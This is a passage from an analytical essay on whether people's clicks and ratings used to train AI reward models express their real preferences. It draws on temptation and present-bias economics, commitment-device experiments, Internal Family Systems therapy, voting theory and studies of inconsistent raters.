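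U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The commitment ranking u gives the value of an option when nothing else is available, and the temptation ranking v measures how strongly she is drawn to it. At lunchtime she picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

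Here is how this might work for the writer. Let u be 5 for A and 8 for B, and suppose that only A tempts her:

| | If the temptation of A is 2 | If the temptation of A is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for A | 7 | 9 |
| u + v for B | 8 | 8 |
| She picks | B | A |
| Value of being shown both | 8 − 2 = 6 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Value of being shown only B | 8 | 8 |

On this model, a rating given in the moment reflects a compromise between the two rankings. The data don't include the effort it takes her to click on B. If she clicks on A because the temptation outweighs B's advantage, the data don't show that B had an advantage at all. In the right-hand case, a reward model that learned u + v perfectly would score the praise one point above the criticism, although her commitment ranking puts it three points below.

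Only the sum of the two rankings affects whether she picks A or B, so those choices could never separate the rankings, but her choices between menus could. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if preferences over menus satisfy four axioms, a commitment ranking and a temptation ranking can represent them. Three of the axioms adapt standard ones to menus. The fourth requires that she rank the combination of two menus no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. They acknowledge that this excludes some plausible cases, such as temptations that add up as the menu gets longer. Their approach still suggests a question that ordinary rating forms leave out, which is whether she would rather the chatbot hadn't shown her A at all.

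### Naive and sophisticated raters

How people deal with present bias also depends on whether they expect it. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare people with identical preferences, including the same β, who differ only in how they expect to behave later. Sophisticated people know they will be tempted, while naive people think their future selves will share their current preferences.

Both kinds of writer click on A if they rate the answers while reading them, so the rating records the same momentary preference. If the website asks them the day before which answer they want, both say B. They differ only when it asks them to predict their own clicks. The naive writer predicts B because that is what she wants now, while the sophisticated writer correctly predicts A. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, since they take precautions against temptation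 but keep expecting to have more willpower tomorrow.

Foresight can make people behave worse. Suppose someone has a bottle of wine that would give her 3 units of pleasure tonight, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after, and she gives any later pleasure half weight (β = 0.5). If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 9, which is worth 4.5 to her tonight, so she leaves the bottle alone. Tomorrow she compares 5 with 4.5 and drinks it. If she is sophisticated, she realises tonight that she would drink it tomorrow. Waiting is then worth only 2.5, so she drinks it tonight and gets the least pleasure. A writer trying to wean herself off flattery could reason the same way. If she is sure she will give in tomorrow, she has less reason to hold out tonight, and her click on A would partly reflect that expectation.

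### Why demand for commitment is evidence of conflict

Someone whose preferences don't conflict gains nothing from having fewer options. Losing an option makes her worse off if she would have chosen it and otherwise makes no difference. Yet people do restrict their own options. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Laibson recounts that Robert Strotz, who published the first formal theory of such behaviour in 1956, took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

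Suppose the day before she reads the answers, the writer can lock the chatbot so that it gives her only criticism. If she is present-biased and sophisticated, she knows she would otherwise choose praise, so she values the locked chatbot at 4 and the unlocked one at 2.5. She would give up as much as 1.5 units for the lock. If she is present-biased but naive, she expects to choose the criticism anyway and sees no point in the lock. Demand for commitment can therefore reveal conflict only in people who anticipate it.

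It can also help to rule out other explanations for a reversal. One is new information. If she asks for criticism on Monday and learns on Tuesday that her editor has cut the chapter, she has good reason to prefer encouragement. Another is uncertainty. Suppose she has no present bias but thinks there is a 50% chance that anything she doesn't have yet will fall through. The day before reading, the praise is worth 2.5 to her and the criticism is worth 4. When the praise is in front of her, it is worth 5 and the criticism is still worth 4. Present bias produced the same numbers, but this writer wouldn't want the lock. If she keeps her options open, half the time she gets the praise, worth 5, and otherwise she waits for the criticism, worth 4 on average. That averages 4.5, compared with 4 if she locks herself in.

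### Commitment experiments

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people whose preferences reverse also want to commit themselves. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They asked whether clients would rather have 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and about 15 minutes later, whether they would rather have 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. On questions like these, 27.5% of people were more impatient about the near dates than the distant ones, as present bias predicts, and 19.8% were more impatient about the distant ones.

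The bank then offered a new savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but except in an emergency, clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened an account, and most of them also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. The difference was a modest 411 pesos, or about $8.

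Women whose answers reversed towards the present were significantly more likely to open an account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. This is the study's best evidence that these reversals were more than noise, and reversals in the other direction did not predict who would open an account. But the researchers attributed those other reversals mostly to noise, and if noise is equally common in both directions, it could also explain most of the 27.5% who reversed towards the present. The study also asked similar questions about rice and ice cream, but only the answers about money predicted who would open an account. That is awkward for the theory, because ice cream is a much better example of an immediate pleasure than cash, which people can spend whenever they like.

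The account may also have appealed to people who had no trouble with self-control. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out that clients could have used it to keep money from a spouse, or from relatives and friends who might ask for help. Their experiment, with the same bank, tested a commitment that is harder to explain this way. Smokers could deposit their own money for six months without interest and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

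Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos each by the end, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. The researchers gave everyone a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was about 9% to 15%, depending on how the researchers treated missing tests. The comparison includes everyone who received the offer, so the difference doesn't simply reflect the greater determination of the people who signed. But it isn't clear that the money was responsible. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that frequent contact with the bank's deposit collectors may have accounted for some of the effect.

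Of the smokers who signed the contract, 66% failed to quit. Before the bank offered it, 74% of the signers had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned it down. The signers seem to have known they needed help but underestimated how much, though Giné and colleagues also allow that some knew the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt. Those who failed had deposited much less than those who quit, which limited their losses. *When Commitment Fails*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that 55% of clients defaulted in another Philippine savings scheme, where they chose their own penalty for missing payments.

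The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied phone use, which is closer to the writer's situation, in *Digital Addiction* (2022). Letting people set limits on their own future screen time substantially reduced their use.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Almost nine in ten smokers turned down the contract, and more than seven in ten bank clients turned down the account. Some may have had no conflict, or not foreseen one. Others may have known their weakness but worried about needing the money or distrusted the bank. Refusals would be just as ambiguous if a chatbot let its users switch off praise. A writer who switched it off would give fairly good evidence that she didn't endorse her clicks on A, but one who left it on might be just as conflicted.

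## What changes if a person is seen as made up of parts?

Thaler and Shefrin divided a person into a planner and a doer to explain failures of self-control. Therapists who practise internal family systems (IFS) expect every client to have many parts, meaning semi-independent sides of a person with their own aims and feelings. If they are right, the writer's wish to stop liking praise may come from a part too, and may represent her no better than the liking does.

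### Managers, firefighters and exiles

Richard Schwartz, an American family therapist, developed IFS in the 1980s. *Trauma's New Look* (McAllen, 2025) recounts that he had tried to cure young people with bulimia by changing how their families got along. When this didn't work, he asked the patients why. They told him that whenever something went wrong, an inner critic attacked them and left another part of them feeling worthless and lonely, which was so dreadful that they binged to escape it. Schwartz adds in an interview (*No Bad Parts*, Sounds True) that the binge then set off the critic again. He had seen loops like this between relatives, and he began to treat his patients' minds as families.

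An outline of the model from Schwartz's organisation, the Center for Self Leadership, describes three groups of parts:

- Exiles are young parts that have been through something traumatic. The other parts shut them away to protect the person from their pain and fear.
- Managers run daily life. They try to prevent any hurt or rejection, for example by striving, criticising or looking after other people.
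- Firefighters react when an exile's feelings break through. They try to put the feelings out fast, with drink or binge-eating for instance.

Managers and firefighters therefore have the same goal but use different methods. According to the outline, every part wants something good for the person, however harmful its behaviour, so the therapist tries to find each part a better role rather than remove it. In *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'* (Kseib, 2021), Schwartz says that people are born with their parts and that trauma forces the parts into destructive roles.

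Two parts are polarised when they struggle against each other for influence. A part blends with a person when it takes over, so that she sees everything from its point of view without noticing. Schwartz contrasts the parts with the Self, which he thinks everyone has and describes as calm, confident and compassionate. The aim of the therapy is for the Self to lead, with the parts giving advice.

*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) explains how a therapist separates the Self from a part. The client focuses on a thought, feeling or bodily sensation and notices her attitude towards it. If she feels compassion, the therapist takes this as a sign of the Self. If she feels contempt or alarm, the therapist concludes that a second part is reacting to the first, and turns to the second part next.

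### The writer's three parts

Suppose a teacher once read the writer's story aloud and the class laughed. One part of her, an exile, still carries the shame and fears more of it. Another part, a manager, demands constant improvement so that her book will have no flaws to laugh at. When she reads answer B at the end of a long day, the criticism stirs up the old shame. A third part, a firefighter, wants immediate reassurance, so she clicks on answer A, which supplies it.

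The next morning the manager berates her for needing flattery. This brings the shame closer to the surface, so praise will tempt her even more that evening. The manager and the firefighter have become polarised, although both protect the same exile. Her conflict now has a history and tends to get worse, which is not true of a pair of opposed desires alone.

### Where does the wish to be rid of a desire come from?

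On Frankfurt's theory, the writer disowns her desire for praise because she has a second-order volition against it. An IFS therapist would ask which part the volition came from. If it came from the manager, it arose from fear and is one more desire in the conflict, as Watson suspected higher-order desires were. The second writer, whose stern teachers convinced her that enjoying praise is vanity, would be an even clearer case of this.

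One of Ally and colleagues' patients recalled thinking, before the programme, "I hate this part about me. I love this part about me". Afterwards the patient could look at both parts and see reasons for them. Frankfurt could treat the earlier hatred as evidence about which desires were the patient's own. An IFS therapist would take it to show that the patient was looking at one part from the point of view of another.

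Schwartz gives authority to the Self because of how it treats the parts, so a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire. If the writer became curious about her wish for reassurance, she might find that it protects her from giving up the book, and that her perfectionism protects her from public humiliation. She might then choose answer C, which praises the draft's opening before mentioning the flaw. Or she might still choose B for the sake of the book, without despising herself for enjoying A. The therapy doesn't automatically favor the desire she has been trying to suppress.

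The Self is hard to recognise. The Center for Self Leadership's list of common mistakes includes a therapist believing that the Self is doing the work when a part is. A manager part can sound calm and reasonable, especially to someone who has spent years listening to it. And if compassion is the test, a writer who has thought carefully about her standards and is still hard on herself can never pass, because the therapist can always attribute her severity to a part. Watson also wanted her to judge calmly but left open what she would conclude, whereas Schwartz's test favours gentle conclusions from the start.

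### Evidence for the therapy

The first randomised trial of IFS involved people with rheumatoid arthritis. Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, assigned 39 patients to nine months of IFS groups and 40 to a control group that received educational material by post. After treatment, the IFS patients reported less pain and better physical function than the controls. A year later they still had less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, but there was no lasting benefit for anxiety, self-efficacy or disease activity. Patients reported their own pain and depression, whereas disease activity was assessed by rheumatologists who didn't know which treatment each patient had received. Nine months of company and attention might have produced the same benefits without any talk of parts. Schwartz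 co-wrote the study.

Trials comparing IFS with other active treatments have not found that IFS reduces symptoms more. Haddock, Weiler and colleagues, in *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* (2017), randomly assigned 37 college women to IFS or to an established treatment (cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal psychotherapy). Depression declined in both groups, with no significant difference in how far or how fast. McAllen notes that the study excluded anyone with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts.

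*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) compared an IFS-based programme with nature-based stress reduction in patients with PTSD, with 30 in each group. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Clinician-assessed PTSD symptoms fell substantially in both, again without a significant difference between them. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. The IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* discloses that the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial, and states that the researchers worked independently.

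The most striking figure comes from a study with a weaker design, in which Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues gave 17 adults with PTSD and histories of childhood trauma 16 individual sessions each. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Internal family systems therapy*, 92% of participants no longer met the criteria for PTSD a month after treatment. But the study had no control group, so we don't know how many would have improved anyway. Ally and colleagues' study of 30 patients, 24 of whom completed it, also had no control group. The patients' PTSD symptoms fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and those whose self-compassion grew most tended to improve most, but the researchers warn that either change might have caused the other.

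Therapists have adopted IFS much faster than researchers have tested it. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted 45,764 therapists who mentioned it in one online directory. They worry about clients with psychosis, whom the studies excluded, because encouraging someone with a weak grip on reality to split into parts might disorganise them further. They also point to lawsuits by former clients who accused IFS practitioners of introducing false memories. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that it would need much more research before it could make a recommendation about IFS's effectiveness for PTSD.

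### Do the parts exist?

Schwartz at first took his patients' talk of parts for "a nice metaphor", but in a later book that McAllen quotes, he insists that parts are neither imaginary nor simply metaphors. Clients have to treat their parts as real too. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that a client who looks for the part that is sabotaging her relationship is supposed to discover it, not invent it, and to learn from it whether it accepts a bargain.

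None of the trials tested this. Joss and colleagues' patients improved about as much in a nature-based programme as in one based on parts. Even if the IFS patients had done better, imagining parts might have helped people who had none. In *Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what parts want* (2023), Richard Ngo says he thinks that fears drive inner conflicts and that people resolve them by getting evidence that what they fear won't happen, much as someone might overcome a phobia of dogs by spending time with friendly ones. If he is right, asking a part what it is afraid of could be a good way to find the fear, whether or not the part exists.

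Clients' reports of meeting their parts are also weak evidence, because therapists tell clients what to look for. When McAllen said she was sceptical of IFS, Schwartz asked her to find the scepticism in her body, addressed it as her sceptical part and told her to wait for its answer without thinking. She heard no answer, but a more suggestible client might have.

Schwartz could be wrong about most of this, and the challenge to Frankfurt would still matter for interpreting ratings. It requires only that different motives control a person's clicks at different times, and that her disapproval of one motive can come from another motive she hasn't examined. Several writers have reached similar conclusions without relying on a therapy.

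### Bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), describes a person as a series of selves who bargain with each other. Like Laibson's selves, they differ only in when they choose. Ainslie doesn't give them personalities or childhood wounds. He thinks that people discount a delayed reward hyperbolically:

Value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

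The number k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, the writer's earlier numbers (5 units at once from A, 8 units a day later from B) produce the same reversal as present bias. The day before she reads, B is worth more to her (8/3 against 5/2), but while she is reading, A is worth more (5 against 8/2).

Ainslie's main addition is an account of willpower. Suppose she comes to see tonight's choice as a precedent, so that if she picks praise now she will probably pick it every evening. She is then comparing two series of rewards:

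- Praise on five evenings: 5 + 5/2 + 5/3 + 5/4 + 5/5 = 11.4
- Criticism on five evenings: 8/2 + 8/3 + 8/4 + 8/5 + 8/6 = 11.6

Criticism now comes out ahead, although her tastes haven't changed. With only four evenings at stake, praise would still have been slightly ahead. Her best outcome tonight would be to enjoy the praise and have all her later selves choose criticism. Each later self would like the same exception, so her selves are like people who benefit from cooperating but are tempted to cheat. If she gives in tonight, she has less reason tomorrow to trust that choosing criticism once will lead her to keep choosing it.

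People in this position look for exceptions that won't count as precedents, such as a birthday or a miserable week. The writer may be making such an exception when she clicks A. When she clicks B, she may be obeying a rule that she has come to find oppressive, a possibility that fits Ainslie's view that personal rules can make people rigid.

Bratman objected that tonight's choice may be a sign of what she will do later without influencing it. If so, picking B to secure better evenings in future would be a mistake. Ainslie's account works best if she will remember tonight's choice and gain or lose confidence because of it.

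### How literally to take several selves

The social theorist Jon Elster edited *The Multiple Self* (1986), a collection of essays on whether a person can really contain several. His introduction distinguishes many things people mean by this, including self-deception, successive selves, selves that exist side by side and hierarchies like Frankfurt's. He advises against taking any of it very literally, apart from a few pathological cases. He thinks there is normally exactly one person, who may have trouble coordinating her beliefs and motives, and it is up to her to sort them out. On Elster's view, the writer can't excuse her click by attributing it to a firefighter.

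Kaj Sotala brought the idea into discussions of AI with a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI. The first post, *Sequence introduction*, grants that it is often useful to think of people as agents who act on their beliefs to achieve their goals. But Sotala calls this a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. Sotala (2019) argues in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* that many of the forum's foundational posts go wrong because they assume that humans are agents.

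In one of the posts, Sotala explains IFS by imagining a robot that has to avoid repeating past disasters. Its designer might have it store memories of them, plan ahead to avoid anything similar and react with emergency measures when a disaster seems close. These functions correspond to exiles, managers and firefighters, but nothing in the design requires little people with personalities. The example shows that such a mind is possible, but not that human minds work this way. If they do, "what the writer wants" may not exist in the form an AI system assumes when it tries to learn it from her clicks.

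### Parts as voters

If several parts of a person want different things, somebody or something has to settle what the person does. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause addressed this problem in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", a chapter of Elster's book. The title refers to Faust's complaint that he has two souls in his breast. Steedman and Krause treated a person's conflicting points of view as voters, each with its own ranking of the options, and applied voting theory to them.

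Here is how the writer's three parts might rank the three answers:

| Part | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reassurance | A (praise) | C (both) | B (criticism) |
| Fears shame | C | B | A |
| Demands improvement | B | A | C |

The part that seeks reassurance wants as much praise as possible. The part that fears shame would rather hear about the flaw now, preferably gently, than have reviewers find it. The part that demands improvement likes B best. It ranks C last because C's compliment might let her shrug off the flaw, whereas she would recognise A as flattery and ask someone else.

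Suppose the parts decide each comparison by majority vote. A beats C by two to one because the part that seeks reassurance and the part that demands improvement both prefer A. C beats B and B beats A by the same margin. Each part's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

If the writer rated the three pairs this way, no set of rewards could fit her clicks, because A's reward would have to be higher than C's, C's higher than B's, and B's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when all three rewards are equal, so she would look indifferent even if every part had strong preferences. A Borda count, which awards points by rank, also gives a three-way tie. If the website ran a knockout, showing her one pair and then the winner against the remaining answer, the remaining answer would always win: B if the first pair was A and C, A if it was C and B, and C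 if it was B and A.

A different rule might seem to solve this, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any combination of the parts' rankings into one consistent ranking for the person. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- If every part prefers one answer to another, so does the person.
- Her ranking of two answers depends only on how the parts rank those two.
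- No single part gets its way in every comparison regardless of the others.

According to *Arrow and Democratic Practice*, the usual response is to relax one of the assumptions until the paradox disappears. Dropping the last condition would put one part permanently in charge, which is what an IFS therapist tries to prevent. A more promising option is to count the strength of each part's preferences as well as their order. Comparing strengths between citizens is notoriously difficult, but the writer may be able to feel that she wants reassurance more than improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula already adds commitment and temptation in this way. But if some of her parts exist to warn her of danger, the strength of a preference is a poor guide to its importance.

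### Why parts are unlike citizens

A voting rule takes the voters and their rankings as given, but the writer can change how her parts rank the options. If she convinced the part that demands improvement that she would take the flaw in C seriously, it might rank C above A. C would then beat both A and B by two to one, which would end the cycle. Schwartz's patients try to do something like this, and Elster would presumably say that it is what a person does when she makes up her mind. So a cycle among parts may be only a stage in her thinking. But clicking on an answer takes seconds, and she may fill in a rating form before she has finished thinking.

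Counting the parts is harder to justify. Each citizen gets one vote because citizens are separate people with equal standing, and there is no obvious reason to extend this to a liking for praise. It's also unclear how many parts there are. The Center for Self Leadership's outline gives the number as "indeterminate". Suppose the writer decides that her demand for improvement is really two demands, ambition and perfectionism, which rank the answers the same way. B now beats A by three to one and ties with C, while A beats C by three to one. This makes B the only answer that no other answer beats, though she has changed only how she divides up her desires.

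Even if the writer's parts are illusory, majority voting has the same problem. She could be a single person judging answers by comfort, safety and usefulness, and a majority vote among those three criteria would produce the same cycle. But she would owe the criteria nothing. She could decide that comfort shouldn't count when she is revising a chapter without wronging anyone, whereas a citizen who loses a vote can complain of unfair treatment.

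## How consistent are one person's ratings, and is the inconsistency inner conflict?

If different parts of the writer controlled her clicks on different evenings, she would sometimes pick A and sometimes B from the same pair of answers. Researchers can look for such reversals when one person has rated the same thing twice, but most rating datasets have too few repeat ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets with enough to try, and concluded that ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences at all.

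### How often people contradict themselves

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, with some encouragement to raise controversial ones. They scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a number from 1 to 100 that they didn't see. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which 100 people scored 150 requests that someone might send to a chatbot, from 0 if answering would be harmless to 100 if it would do the greatest possible harm.

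Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. When the researchers repeated the calculation on a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, 55% were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, and the 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one request was worse than the other, for example because it asked for more of a pupil's personal details, so a sensible rater should score the two differently. The paper's more detailed breakdown implies that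 in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had given the worse request a clearly higher score. Without those cases, the PluriHarms rate would be about 20%.

The equivalent pairs are better evidence. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these pairs, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

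### Four explanations, none of them inner conflict

To find out what lies behind such contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases, 57%).** The rater has no opinion to express. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
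- **Constructed preferences (14 cases, 32%).** The rater has no ready-made preference and builds one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Different considerations may come to mind next time.
- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases, 9%).** The score reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or careless reading. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
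- **Genuine preferences (1 case, 2%).** The rater has a real attitude, which may not have settled yet.

The first two categories come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people may choose one option but score the other higher, and that they choose differently when the same odds are described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

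The percentages describe 44 cases that the researchers selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. Some of these cases probably didn't involve two separate occasions either. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. Some of the prompts in the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person," which few people would type twice in exactly the same words. Four of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might be the slider's default position.

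Inner conflict has no category of its own. The closest case is the single genuine preference, from the person who scored the model's agreement with the remark about insurrection at 63 and 85. The researchers attribute the difference to "genuine ambivalence", but they inferred this from the political topic and the moderate scores because nobody had asked the rater.

They classified the other cases similarly. If they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about a reply, they usually called the scores a non-attitude, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries in that category. That is probably right for most greetings, but a lonely user might enjoy a chatbot's warm welcome and wish she didn't, and her scores could vary just as widely.

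### Is Kanye West a good role model?

One PRISM participant asked a model whether Kanye West was a good role model. The model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character required looking carefully at what they had said and done. The participant rated this reply 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on which quality the rater happened to notice.

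The same scores could come from someone who was ambivalent all along. Suppose he wants chatbots to stay neutral about public figures but also wants a straight answer when he asks a question. He has both desires each time he rates the reply, and his score depends on which is stronger at the moment. Unlike a rater who has no settled view until the question prompts one, he had both desires before anyone asked. He may also wish he cared less about hearing his own opinion of West confirmed, which would make his conflict like the writer's.

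A third possibility is that he imagined different circumstances each time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that many comparisons leave out information that would reverse the answer. A physics student and a five-year-old who ask why the sky is blue need different explanations. The paper borrows Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are meant to apply in all circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, and suggests that most ratings are non-basic. The man rating the reply about West might have been thinking first of a news service and then of a conversation with his teenage son. In that case his preferences are consistent, and the form left out the detail they depend on.

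Ghafouri and colleagues accept that their categories are interpretations and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like an unstable constructed preference. The same limitation applies to ambivalence.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Developers often decide whether content is harmful by majority vote among a few raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This happens because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, and the researchers counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", so a shift of that size changes some verdicts to "harmful".

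The exact figure is hard to reproduce from the details in the paper. Its simulations drew five raters at a time. When all five came from the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped, and when all five came from the less consistent half, 11 flipped. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the reported figure may combine flips from both selections. If so, removing only the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of the verdicts.

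Neither figure measures whether the verdicts are right. There is no independent standard of harm to check them against, and strict raters can be consistently too strict. The measure of consistency also favours strict raters. For each theme, such as privacy, the researchers compared the spread of a person's scores within the theme with the spread in random sets of the same person's scores. But Li and colleagues designed their requests to range from benign to harmful. Someone who gives 90 to every privacy request therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a stranger's home address, though the second person may be paying closer attention to the differences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

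### Carelessness and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why people contradict themselves. They report that the contradictions persist among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently, and that the contradictions depend on the wording and the type of content.

This shows that carelessness doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, but it could still explain much of it. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, but the rest typically spent 65 minutes on the task and could have lost focus between checks. Carelessness could also depend on content, since one would expect people to read a dull greeting less closely.

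Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters by extending the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how erratic each rater is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that developers should treat the four categories differently, by discarding non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, fixing whatever causes the artifacts and training on genuine preferences. A model that treats all four as different amounts of noise doesn't allow for this. They also note that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards lower harm scores, whereas standard noise models assume that errors cancel out.

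The second point is weaker than the first because a statistician could add a term for raters who lean one way, though the term would not explain why they do.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, including how long the patient had waited, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

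Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions with valid answers, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. They were also less consistent when they weighed more features and slightly less so when they took longer to decide. If carelessness were the main cause, we would expect quick answers to be less consistent than slow ones.

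The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this, because evenly matched patients would have a smaller reward gap. The gap is about 1.4 for someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, and 2.8 for someone who does so 6% of the time. The formula accounts less well for people whose priorities shift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

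They then divided people by whether their answers to the repeated choices were stable and whether their fitted models were stable:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, starting from more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many features in much the same way |
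| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weighed many features and kept changing the weights |

AI models trained on these choices were worse at predicting people who were unstable in both respects than people who were stable in both. The gap in error rate was 16 percentage points for a neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula and trained on each person separately. It was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question in different ways. But for the least stable group, the personal models' predictions also tended to get worse over time, as one would expect if people's priorities were shifting.

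Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from arbitrary ones, which it should ignore. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or got tired and taken a shortcut. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even from several sessions, can't show which happened.

The choices don't reveal inner conflict either. A participant can struggle to choose between a patient with four children and one who has waited nine years, yet have no wish to care less about either. She faces a difficult trade-off between first-order desires. Another participant might hold a patient's drinking against him and be ashamed of doing so. Her choices would then express a desire that she disowns, yet they might be perfectly consistent.

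### How to tell conflict from noise

One sign of conflict is that reversals go in a predictable direction. Suppose 100 writers each rate the same pair of answers in the evening and again the next morning. In one group, each writer picks A with a 75% chance at both times. In the other, the pull of praise is stronger in the evening, so the chance is 90% then and 60% in the morning. If each writer's two clicks are otherwise independent, we would expect roughly these results:

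| | Random variation | Evening temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A in the evening | 75 | 90 |
| Pick A in the morning | 75 | 60 |
| Switch from A to B overnight | 19 | 36 |
| Switch from B to A overnight | 19 | 6 |
| Share of all clicks that go to A | 75% | 75% |

A developer who pooled the clicks would get the same Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1 for both groups. The difference appears only in the direction of the switches, and the developer would need to know who clicked and when to see it. Mood could work the same way, if writers reliably chose praise after a bad day and criticism after a good one.

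Two of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms show why the direction of rating changes matters. On each pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, the changes nearly cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65, so the first wording reliably seemed more dangerous. That difference rules out pure noise, but it doesn't suggest that anyone was torn about reactors. Similarly, a writer who prefers praise in the evening may just be too tired to use criticism.

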